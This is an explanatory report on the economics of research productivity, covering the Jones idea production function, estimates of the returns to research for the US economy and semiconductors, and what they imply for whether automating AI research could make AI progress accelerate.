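# Using the economics of research productivity to estimate the returns to AI research

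## The idea production function and the returns to research effort

In the economics of growth, the returns to research effort measure roughly how much a technology improves in the long run when the research behind it expands. Economists estimate them for whole economies, computer chips and crops because they bear on whether living standards can keep rising as they have. AI forecasters use the same quantity to ask whether progress would speed up or fade if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

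Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the AI share of its approved code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how quickly AI companies are automating their own research. Writing code is only part of research, but if AI could also do the rest, better AI would amount to a larger research workforce, which would make AI better still. However, people find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) weighs these forces by comparing the growth of AI software's efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Interpreting that comparison requires an equation linking effort to progress,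 and most of the debate relies on one that the economist Charles Jones devised for national economies.

### The Jones equation

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, took issue with a prediction of the growth models then current, namely that an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster. The record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. Jones kept the view that research drives growth and changed the idea production function, the equation relating the rate of improvement to research effort and to the level of technology already reached. In the notation of this report it reads

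growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology that research improves, such as productivity for an economy, transistor density for chips, or yield for a crop. Its growth rate is proportional (5% a year, for example) rather than absolute. I is research effort, which might be the number of researchers or research spending converted into an equivalent number of researchers. The constant θ sets the scale, and its value depends on the choice of units.

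The exponent λ measures the returns to simultaneous effort. If λ = 1, doubling this year's researchers doubles this year's growth rate. If λ = 3/4, doubling them raises it by only 68%, perhaps because several teams chase the same discovery, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how strongly returns diminish as the technology improves. If β = 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good. If β = 2, they achieve a quarter.

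The values of λ and β are not settled. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use λ = 1 as their benchmark in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the best-known attempt to measure diminishing returns across many fields. They note that the literature has reached no consensus on λ and that some economists have considered values above one.

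Bloom and colleagues work mainly with research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of A divided by research effort. When λ = 1, this equals θ · A^(−β), so any positive β makes research productivity fall as the technology improves. Under this definition, an "idea" is whatever raises A by a given percentage. A wheat programme that adds one bushel per acre every year with the same staff therefore has falling research productivity, since one bushel is a shrinking fraction of the yield. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is a convention, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

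Much of the older theory corresponds to β = 0. A then drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. Economists call such models fully endogenous. Paul Romer's classic 1990 model has β = 0 and λ = 1. In that model, a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently enlarging the research workforce, which is a large part of why economists found the model attractive. Some later versions keep the same steady growth as the workforce expands, by spreading researchers over a growing number of products.

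When β is positive, the model is semi-endogenous, and a fixed research staff keeps making progress but at a declining percentage rate. If β = 1 and a technology starts out growing at 5% a year, constant effort doubles it in 20 years. By then it is growing at 2.5% a year, so the next doubling takes 40 years. Steady exponential growth therefore requires ever more research effort. In Jones's version, an economy's long-run growth rate depends on how fast the supply of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth.

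### Deriving r from growth rates

Suppose a field is on a balanced growth path, with A and I each growing at its own constant rate. The left-hand side of the Jones equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too: the drag from A^(−β) has to cancel the push from I^λ exactly. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

0 = −β · (growth rate of A) + λ · (growth rate of I)

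and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

This ratio r is the returns to research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give this derivation in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate the equation. They call dividing the two growth rates the "naive" method, suitable for rough work. This report calls that method the growth-rate ratio. In terms of levels, r means that doubling research inputs multiplies the technology level by 2^r, so the level doubles if returns are 1 and quadruples if they are 2. Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI used this interpretation in 2025 to explain the debate to a general audience.

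For example, if a field has 100 researchers, their number grows 10% a year, and the technology they work on improves 5% a year, then r = 5/10 = 0.5. After about seven years, the field has 200 researchers, but the technology still improves 5% a year.

| Year (rounded) | Researchers | Technology level A | Growth of A per year | Growth per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% |
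| 7 | 200 | 1.41 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 14 | 400 | 2.00 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 21 | 800 | 2.83 | 5% | 0.625% |

Each doubling of effort multiplies A by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The last column shows research productivity, which halves every seven years, a fall of about 10% a year.

The returns in this example are poor, but the research productivity column does not show that. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so when growth is steady, it falls at the same rate as effort rises. Had the same expanding workforce produced 20% growth a year, r would have been 2 and research productivity would still have fallen by 10% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 5.3% a year in the US economy between 1930 and 2015, and 6.8% a year in the effort to keep doubling the density of computer chips between 1971 and 2014. These rates of decline are similar, but chip density grew about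 35% a year while economy-wide productivity grew slowly, so β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. With λ = 1, r is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy.

The ratio has two limits. It cannot separate λ from β, since λ = 1 with β = 2 gives the same r as λ = 1/2 with β = 1. It also equals r only if the field has settled down, with A growing at r times the growth rate of effort. Under the equation, fields tend toward that state. If A is growing faster, difficulty accumulates faster than effort can offset it, and A's growth slows to that rate. But the adjustment can take a long time, and Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio can mislead when λ is small. This is one reason they use more complex statistical methods on data such as the improvement of chess programs.

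### When the technology does the research

So far research effort has grown for reasons outside the equation, as universities train people and firms hire them. Now let the technology supply it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets the case up as follows. AI does all the research, the stock of computing hardware is fixed, and A measures how many human-equivalent hours of research the software gets out of a given amount of computing. Doubling A then doubles research effort, so I = k · A for some constant k. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

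growth rate of A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

How growth changes as A rises depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up. If they are equal, it continues at a constant rate, and if β exceeds λ, it fades. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

If r = 0.5, research effort must grow by 10% a year to keep A growing at 5% a year. Software that improves by 5% a year supplies only 5% more research effort, so growth slows. If r = 2, the same growth in A requires only 2.5% more effort a year. The software still supplies 5% more, so growth speeds up.

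If λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year, β determines how long later doublings take. With β = 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes two years and the third takes four. With β = 1/2, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. In this second case, the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total, at which point A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is absurd as a literal forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The useful implication of r above 1 is that growth speeds up for as long as r stays above 1.

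*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two feedback loops that the algebra above combines. In the first, which is already present in the Jones equation with human researchers, existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier or harder. With a fixed number of researchers, this loop could accelerate growth only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries became easier fast enough to raise the percentage growth rate despite the rising level it is measured against. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors do not find a negative β. In the second loop, which automation would strengthen, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which in turn contributes to research.

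A high r means that research effort yields large gains, but growth accelerates only if those gains in turn increase research effort. Chips have an r of about 5, far above 1, yet their growth rate stayed near 35% a year for four decades. Better chips do make better design tools, but research effort on chips grew by only about 7% a year, much more slowly than transistor density.

### What A has to measure

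An r of 1 is therefore a meaningful threshold only when A multiplies research effort. Wheat yields do not, since doubling the yield of a field does not double the number of plant breeders. For wheat, r still shows how much research a given rise in yields requires, but there is no qualitative difference between an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1.

This is less clear-cut for AI, because software efficiency can mean several things. Inference efficiency is the amount of work a trained model does per unit of computing. If it doubles, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, and as Ho and Whitfill note, the assumption that effort is proportional to A holds exactly. Training efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Improving it lets a company train a more capable model on the same hardware, and the direct result is cleverer AI researchers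 rather than more of them. Effort is then proportional to A only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. Chan and colleagues assume this in their calculation but call the assumption "potentially questionable". Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates. It draws a line at r = 1 across several kinds of software, but its computer-vision data measure training efficiency, and its data on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, measure how much experience a program needs. For those two kinds, the line is not an exact boundary between acceleration and fading.

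Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, changes the condition for acceleration to account for this problem. Since the technology level A "has no natural units", he lets research effort per unit of computing rise in proportion to A^η, where η can be any positive number. Progress then accelerates if λη > β, or equivalently if r · η > 1. If someone estimates r = 1.5 from training efficiency, but doubling training efficiency raises effective research effort by only 41% (η = 0.5), the product is 0.75 and progress fades even though r is above 1. With η = 2, progress would accelerate even if r were 0.6, because the product would be 1.2.

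Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In his model, people always do some of the tasks, and these tasks hold back the rest. Acceleration then requires a second inequality, λμ > (1 − σ)β. Here μ is how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks as A rises, and σ, a number between 0 and 1, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If this inequality fails, more efficient AI cannot compensate, because the human-only tasks would limit progress even with an unlimited supply of automated researchers.

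### What an estimate needs

Any estimate of r, for an economy or an AI company, combines an output series, an input series and a rule connecting them. The output series stands in for A. Given a measure X, Erdil and colleagues suggest using whichever of X, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. The input series stands in for I and can be a measure such as the number of researchers, research spending or the number of published papers. The rule is usually the Jones equation and a method of fitting it. The growth-rate ratio requires only an average growth rate for each series. Estimating θ, λ and β separately requires at least four dated measurements of A and a record of research effort over the intervals between them.

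## Time-series tests on the US economy

Under Romer's 1990 model, five times as many researchers should mean five times the growth rate. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose about that much, from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so growth of 2% a year should have become 10%. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) compared the rise in researchers with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and declined in France and Japan, even though Japan's research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987.

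Income per person had grown just as steadily over a longer span. Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US GDP per person between 1880 and 1929 and extended it to 1987, where it overestimated the actual figure by only about 5%. Schooling and research had expanded greatly in the meantime, yet either they had not permanently raised the growth rate or something else had cancelled their effect. The evidence is less precise than the 5% error suggests. A 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so growth could have doubled without the test detecting it, though a fivefold rise is well outside that range.

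Bloom and colleagues later extended the comparison back to the 1930s. They measured output as average TFP growth in each decade. They measured input as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing investment in intellectual property from the national accounts by the earnings of college-educated men. That investment is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. From the 1930s to the years after 2000, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Research productivity rose in the 1990s, against the trend, because TFP growth increased by a larger factor than research effort did.

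These figures come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues quote a slightly lower β for the whole economy, 3.1 instead of 3.4, from the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. With λ = 1, a β of 3.1 gives an r of 0.32. It also means that once productivity has doubled, the same number of researchers raises it at only about a ninth of the former rate.

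### The product-variety reply

The analysis so far treats the economy as a single technology, but researchers work on many products, and the number of products grows. In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and other economists built models that account for this. In these models, a larger population has more people who can enter an industry with a new product, so research effort spreads over more products. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. If the population doubles, there may be 2,000 researchers and 200 products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves by 2% a year. Research productivity for the whole economy has halved, although no product has become harder to improve.

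With Q as the number of products, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ · (I/Q)^λ

These models set β = 0, so the term A^(−β) drops out. Economists usually call them Schumpeterian, but "product-variety models" is more descriptive. They are fully endogenous, meaning that a country that devotes a constant share of its resources to research keeps growing at a constant rate, and raising that share makes it grow faster permanently. In a semi-endogenous economy, raising the share increases growth only temporarily.

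If the product-variety theory is right, the r of about 0.3 for the US economy combines two effects: improvements getting harder to find, and research being spread across more products. Doubling the number of researchers while holding the number of products fixed would then permanently raise the growth rate, which one would not predict from an r of 0.3.

Bloom and colleagues answer an extreme version of this reply, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. A is then the number of products, and constant research productivity would again mean that a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth in A. The aggregate data contradict this, just as they contradict Romer. But the argument does not cover the mixed case in the example above, where the number of products grows and each one also improves. Bloom and colleagues accept that aggregate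 data cannot settle that case, so most of their paper studies individual technologies.

Jones objects to the mixed case on theoretical grounds, calling it a "double knife-edge". It requires β to be exactly zero and the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to population. If β is zero but the number of products grows slightly more slowly than the population, the growth rate rises without limit as the population grows. If β is even slightly positive, constant effort per product no longer sustains constant growth.

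### What cointegration tests look for

Both theories are consistent with steady growth alongside rising research, so economists have looked for finer differences in how the series should move together under each theory. Their main tool is cointegration, which relies on a distinction between two kinds of series.

A stationary series returns to a stable average after a disturbance. The annual growth rate of US productivity behaves this way, so a bad year does not make the next decade's growth rates lower. But a bad year does lower the level of productivity, and nothing automatically brings the level back to its old path. Such a series has a unit root, meaning that each year's value is last year's value, carried over in full, plus a new change.

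Two series with unit roots normally drift apart, but if some fixed combination of them is stationary, they are cointegrated. Wheat prices in two neighbouring towns are an example. Either price could end up almost anywhere over several decades, but the gap between them stays small because traders buy in the cheaper town and sell in the more expensive one.

Taking logarithms of the Jones equation shows what should be cointegrated under semi-endogenous growth:

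log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ · log I − β · log A

If the growth rate on the left is stationary, the right-hand side must be too. Since log I and log A both drift upward, they must be cointegrated, with A rising by r% in the long run for each 1% rise in I. A successful test would yield an estimate of r. In the product-variety equation, A does not appear on the right, so I/Q, the ratio of research to the number of products, must be stationary by itself.

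Economists check these predictions with two standard tests. The null hypothesis of the augmented Dickey–Fuller test is that a series has a unit root, and a small p-value is evidence against it. The null hypothesis of the Johansen test is that no cointegrating relationship exists. Both tests have little power in short series. For the Johansen test, this works against semi-endogenous theory, which predicts cointegration. With fifty annual observations, the test may fail to find cointegration only because there are too few data.

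### Results of the tests

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, ran the best-known comparison, using US data from 1950 to 2000. The results favoured the product-variety theory, which Howitt had helped to create. US productivity grew by an average of 1.40% a year, with no significant trend. Over the same period, the growth rate of the number of researchers in the five largest industrial economies fell by more than two-thirds. Under the Jones equation, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it fell only until about 1975 and then rose. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, as the product-variety theory requires.

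Formal tests supported the same conclusion. Ha and Howitt tried three measures of research effort and found no cointegration between any of them and productivity. The closest had a Johansen trace statistic of 12.82, below the 13.33 needed for significance at the 10% level. They then divided research by a proxy for the number of products in seven different ways, and rejected a unit root in all seven ratios at the 5% level.

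They also fitted both theories to the early part of the data and used them to forecast the rest. Across twelve variants, the semi-endogenous model's average forecast error was almost twice as large as the other model's (8.51 against 4.35), because it kept forecasting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

Other economists repeated the comparison with different data. *Semi-Endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Madsen 2007) used a century of data from the rich countries of the OECD. *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain the Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production* (Ang and Madsen 2009) studied Asian economies that had grown exceptionally fast. *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (Saunoris 2013) re-examined the models with US data up to 2007.

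All three favoured the product-variety theory, but Kruse-Andersen's *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, which extends the US record to 2014, favours semi-endogenous growth. It uses a cointegrated vector autoregression, a system of equations in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables, to look for a long-run relationship between productivity, research intensity and total employment. Including employment helps distinguish the theories. In a semi-endogenous economy, a larger workforce means more researchers and so a higher level of productivity, whereas in the product-variety theory the extra products absorb the extra researchers. The estimates also imply that growth in GDP per worker will slow to between zero and 1.1% a year.

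| Study | Data | Approach | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | US, 1950–2000 | Trends, unit-root and Johansen tests, forecasts | Product-variety |
| Madsen | OECD countries, about a century | Several indicators of innovation and product variety | Product-variety |
| Ang and Madsen | Six Asian economies, 1953–2006 | Comparison of the two theories | Product-variety, with limited support for semi-endogenous |
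| Saunoris | US, 1960–2007 | Re-examination of the models in the first two rows | Product-variety |
| Kruse-Andersen | US, 1953–2014 | Cointegrated vector autoregression | Semi-endogenous |

### Why the tests disagree

The product-variety theory has the most papers in its favour, but they share data and methods, so they are not independent evidence. Herzer, in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed this literature and found much support for the product-variety theory, but also limitations in every study. Some use patents to measure knowledge, which raises conceptual problems. Another worry is spurious regression. If a researcher regresses one drifting series on another, the usual significance tests tend to show a strong relationship even when the two are unrelated, because both have moved far from where they started.

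A related error arises when one series is stationary and the other is not. Romer's model, for example, explains the growth rate of productivity, which is stationary, by the number of researchers, which is not. A variable that hovers around 1.4% cannot track one that rises indefinitely, and the ordinary statistics for such an "unbalanced" regression are unreliable. *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2022) avoids this problem by entering research staff and research capital spending separately. These two series are cointegrated, so a combination of them can be stationary and can be used to explain a stationary growth rate. The paper finds that more research had no significant effect on growth rates in 19 OECD countries between 1965 and 2016, but did have a significant effect in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016.

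Luintel and Pourpourides conclude that the scale of research matters while an economy is still approaching its long-run path. This again counts against Romer's model for mature economies, but it doesn't distinguish between the two models that followed it. Emerging economies also grow by adopting technology from abroad, so they are a poor guide to research at the frontier.

The choice of proxy for product variety may affect the results more. Nobody has a good count of the products in an economy, so Ha and Howitt used quantities that should grow at the same rate, such as employment or GDP. R&D spending relative to GDP had almost no trend, but the number of researchers in the five large economies relative to US employment had a trend steep enough to roughly triple it over the fifty years. The Dickey–Fuller test nevertheless classed both ratios as stationary. The second ratio is still weak support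 for the theory, which needs it to stay constant.

Military research also complicates the spending ratio. US government spending on defence and space research surged in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Ha and Howitt removed it, civilian R&D rose steadily as a share of GDP, and the growth rate of the civilian research workforce no longer had a significant downward trend. They acknowledge that semi-endogenous theory would do better on these trends. Their Johansen tests and forecasts still counted against that theory, but civilian researchers per worker now failed the stationarity test required by the product-variety theory. Ha and Howitt prefer to keep defence and space in the total, partly because military research contributed so much to computing and aeronautics. That argument is reasonable, but the result depends too heavily on it.

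Ha and Howitt's data end in 2000, after 25 years of accelerating productivity. Their strongest evidence against semi-endogenous theory is that the slowdown it forecast had not arrived. Productivity growth has been low since the early 2000s, and Kruse-Andersen's data include a decade of that low growth, which may explain much of the difference in results. The slowdown makes the forecasting evidence against semi-endogenous theory much weaker than it was in 2006, but it does not prove the theory, since economists have offered many explanations for it.

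Defenders of semi-endogenous growth can also say that fifty years is too short because productivity growth adjusts slowly to changes in research, but this can explain much of the discrepancy only if β is low or research takes decades to reach the wider economy. In the Jones equation, near the balanced growth path, the gap between actual growth and its long-run rate closes each year by a fraction of about β times the growth rate of A. With the β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues and growth of 1.4%, that is 4.3% a year, so half the gap closes in 16 years. With β = 0.5, it would take about a century.

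Steady growth in the twentieth century may have been temporary in another sense. According to Ha and Howitt, temporary factors account for about 80% of US growth in the second half of the century in the model from Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002). These factors include rising education and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can continue to rise forever.

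### Does the research input matter at all?

The researchers in the dispute so far have assumed that research drives productivity and disagreed only about the form of the relationship. Erdil and colleagues tested that assumption. They took Bloom and colleagues' US series for 1948 to 2014, added random noise to the Jones equation, and found the parameter values that made the observed productivity record most likely. These were λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5.

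They then set λ to zero, so that research effort has no influence and productivity grows for reasons outside the model. This made the fit only slightly worse. If research effort had no effect, including it would still improve the fit by at least this much about 13% of the time, so the improvement is not significant at the usual 5% level. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the estimates of λ were negative, which would mean that hiring more researchers slows progress.

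This happens because productivity and research effort both rise along fairly smooth exponential trends, which gives them a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues derive a rule of thumb which implies that, at this correlation, 67 yearly observations carry about as much information for separating λ from β as three observations of uncorrelated series would.

Ha and Howitt had encountered the same difficulty but gave it little emphasis. When they fitted the models to the whole period, the typical error was 4.35 for the semi-endogenous model and 4.49 for the product-variety model, compared with 4.67 for a plain exponential trend that left out research.

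A test that cannot exclude λ = 0 does not show that research is useless, because it cannot exclude λ = 1 either, and there is other evidence that research matters. Ha and Howitt cite a study by Marios Zachariadis which found that US industries that spent a larger share of their output on R&D had faster productivity growth between 1963 and 1988. Comparing industries avoids the problem of two national trends moving in parallel, although promising industries may attract research as well as benefit from it. Erdil and colleagues accept that the conclusions of Bloom and colleagues hold if λ is well above zero, but they argue that evidence for such a λ has to come from outside the aggregate data.

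The ratio r looks better determined than either exponent. If λ is positive, the model of Erdil and colleagues gives a median r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The ratio of growth rates is 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. Ha and Howitt, using a different measure of researchers, got 0.26 from a simple regression. This agreement is limited evidence for the value of r, because all three methods essentially divide one trend by another. Any input that grew by 5.15% a year would give the same growth-rate ratio, even if it were unrelated to productivity.

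### What TFP leaves in the residual

The output series also has problems, because TFP can't be observed directly. Economists calculate its growth as a residual, which is output growth minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of income, TFP growth is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. Robert Solow introduced the method in the 1950s. He attributed 87.5% of the rise in US output per worker between 1909 and 1949 to the residual and 12.5% to capital, according to the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*.

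Such a large residual can include much besides new ideas. If capital and workers move from badly run firms to better ones, TFP rises even without new inventions. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, cite an estimate that the shift of market share towards firms with high markups produced about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015. If the same were true of the whole postwar period, ideas would account for only half of the measured growth, and r would fall from 0.27 to about 0.14. Correcting other errors would raise the estimate. For example, free digital services may add little to measured GDP, so TFP growth can understate technical progress.

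Estimates of r also depend on how economists account for education. The more growth they credit to a better-educated workforce, the less remains for TFP, and the lower r becomes. Disputes over the underlying accounts can have even larger effects. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese TFP growth since 1978, one of 3.6% a year and another close to zero, which differ mainly in how much output they assign to China in 1978. US accounts are less contentious, but they show productivity falling between 1976 and 1983, when the country is very unlikely to have lost technical knowledge.

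Growiec and colleagues also object that the input series leaves out research capital, meaning the laboratories, instruments and computers that researchers need. Between 1968 and 2019, the US stock of this capital grew by 3.4% a year, against 2.1% for research labour. They estimated an idea production function that includes both and found an elasticity of substitution between 0.7 and 0.8, which means that extra researchers are a poor replacement for missing equipment. Once they allowed for equipment, research productivity fluctuated around a constant average instead of falling. They conclude that finding ideas has come to require more elaborate equipment, and that equipment has been scarce.

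Their main results use patent applications as the output, and firms may patent more readily than they used to. However, the results largely held with a quality-adjusted version of TFP instead. If they are right, the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues report is partly due to a shortage of a complementary input.

### The same problem in AI data

Estimates for AI software face these same difficulties, with a much shorter record. Algorithmic efficiency, which is also a residual, has risen along a fairly smooth exponential trend, while the number of researchers, their pay and the experimental compute they use have all grown too. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives r, but the result depends on which input is used. If efficiency grows by 60% a year, the number of researchers by 30% and experimental compute by 120%, then r is 2 using researchers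 alone and 0.5 using compute alone. If all the trends are smooth, both inputs fit the past about equally well, but an r of 2 implies that progress would accelerate under fully automated research, while an r of 0.5 implies that it would slow down.

Erdil and colleagues note that an estimate based on researchers could miss the influence of experimental compute. If compute and researchers are complements, as equipment and researchers appear to be in the wider economy, then adding millions of automated researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than we would predict from the historical ratio. Dilution biases the estimate in the opposite direction. When a company's growing staff works on a growing range of products, each product receives less effort than the total headcount implies, so the ratio understates the returns to concentrating on one product.

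Even a reliable estimate of r would not determine the pace of any acceleration. In the earlier example of full automation with r = 2, λ was 1 and each doubling took 71% as long as the one before. With λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using smooth trends, however many years the data cover, but they can using uneven data. For example, Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of research input for the chess program Stockfish, where effort and progress were much less closely correlated. For AI companies, the informative periods would be those when either staff or experimental compute changed abruptly and the other did not.

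## Turning semiconductor research spending into a number of researchers

In economy-wide data, the technology level has to be inferred as a residual, but engineers can count the transistors on a chip. Research effort is harder to measure because companies report their research budgets in dollars, while the idea production function needs a quantity. As they did for the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues divide each year's budget by a wage to get an effective number of researchers. The choice of divisor changes the measured growth of effort, and therefore r.

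### The Moore's law calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues call this number chip density and treat its growth as a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. The 35% is a logarithmic rate, the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by two years, and is equivalent to an annual increase of 41%. Logarithmic rates are convenient for estimating r, as long as both series use them.

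For research effort, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and divide each year's total by the average earnings of American men with a degree. The result was a little over 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, and the version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 has the same figure. Other sets of firms give quite different totals, but the method is the same for all of them:

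growth rate of research effort = ln(18) / 43 years ≈ 6.8% a year (before rounding the 18)

Since density growth stayed at 35% a year while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity fell 18-fold. It fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, density would have been growing by 630% a year by 2014.

With λ = 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A:

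6.8% = β · 35%, so β ≈ 0.2 and r = 1/β ≈ 5

Total growth over the 43 years gives the same result. Density doubled about 21 times, a rise of roughly three million-fold, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. Setting λ to 3/4 would lower β to about 0.15 and leave r unchanged.

So semiconductors, the field with the best-known fall in research productivity, have mild diminishing returns, and the fall was fast because companies expanded research quickly. If they had expanded it by only 4.3% a year, the rate at which research effort grew in the whole US economy from the 1930s, then with an r of 5, density growth would eventually have settled at about 22% a year. Research productivity would have fallen by 4.3% a year instead of 6.8%, even though chips were just as hard to improve. Bloom and colleagues suggest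 that companies kept expanding research because so many industries use chips, and demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify the rising cost.

### Chips and the AI threshold

An r of 5 for chips cannot be compared with the AI threshold of 1, because the threshold assumes that the technology itself supplies the research effort. In chips, the 6.8% annual growth in research effort came from company budgets.

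The value of 5 also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. An engineer could just as well measure progress by the number of transistors along one edge of a square chip, which is the square root of the number on its surface. That number grew by 17.5% a year, so β would be 0.4 and r would be 2.6. Some other units would give values of r below 1.

Tadepalli's more general condition for acceleration is r · η > 1, where η is how strongly research effort responds to the technology level. This condition avoids the problem because switching from the surface count to the edge count halves r and doubles η, leaving their product unchanged. With an r of 5, η would have to exceed 0.2, so each doubling of density would have to add about 15% to research effort without any increase in budgets. The Moore's law data contain no estimate of this effect.

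### Why divide by a wage

Dividing a laboratory's budget by the average wage of its researchers gives the number of researchers it could have hired if it had bought nothing else. Laboratories also buy instruments and materials, and chip research needs a great deal of both, so this number is higher than the number of researchers employed, and it is not obvious why it would be useful.

Bloom and colleagues justify it with what economists call a lab equipment model, in which research uses the same mix of labour and capital as the rest of the economy. They want to test the fully endogenous theory, so they need a measure of effort that stays constant in an economy where that theory is true. The derivation starts from an economy with one good and a fixed number of workers, L. Research spending E is a quantity of that good, or equivalently an amount in constant dollars, and each unit of it adds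 the same absolute amount to the technology level:

increase in A per year = θ · E

Output Y depends on capital K, technology and workers in the standard way, where α is a constant between 0 and 1:

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Dividing both sides by Y^α and rearranging gives

Y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · A · L

On a balanced growth path, capital grows as fast as output, so K/Y is constant and output grows in proportion to A. Now let the economy spend a constant share s of its output on research, so that E = s · Y. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives

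growth rate of A = θ · (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · s · L

Every term on the right-hand side is constant, so this economy grows at a steady rate forever with a fixed population. Its growth is fully endogenous, and a good measure of research productivity should not decline in such an economy.

The wage w is proportional to output per worker, Y/L, and therefore to A. Multiplying and dividing the first equation by w, and dividing by A, gives

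growth rate of A = (θ · w/A) · (E/w)

The second bracket is research spending divided by the wage, or the effective number of researchers. It is constant because spending and wages both rise with A. The first bracket is research productivity, which is constant because w/A is constant. If the fully endogenous theory holds, dividing spending by the wage will therefore show no decline in research productivity, so any decline in real data is evidence against the theory.

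Dividing growth by spending in constant dollars would fail this test. From the first equation, growth per dollar equals θ/A, which falls whenever technology improves. For example, if A grows by 2% a year, output, wages and research spending all double in 35 years. Growth is still 2%, so growth per dollar has halved. But each researcher costs twice as much, so the doubled spending hires the same number of effective researchers, and growth per effective researcher has not changed.

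Matt Clancy gives an example involving equipment in a 2023 review for the OECD. A scientist's salary, after inflation, rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing the budget by the salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget goes to salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but the other half buys four times as much equipment in 2000. The wage method does not count the extra equipment as extra effort. It treats better-equipped scientists as a benefit of growth, and the question is whether such benefits are enough to keep growth steady.

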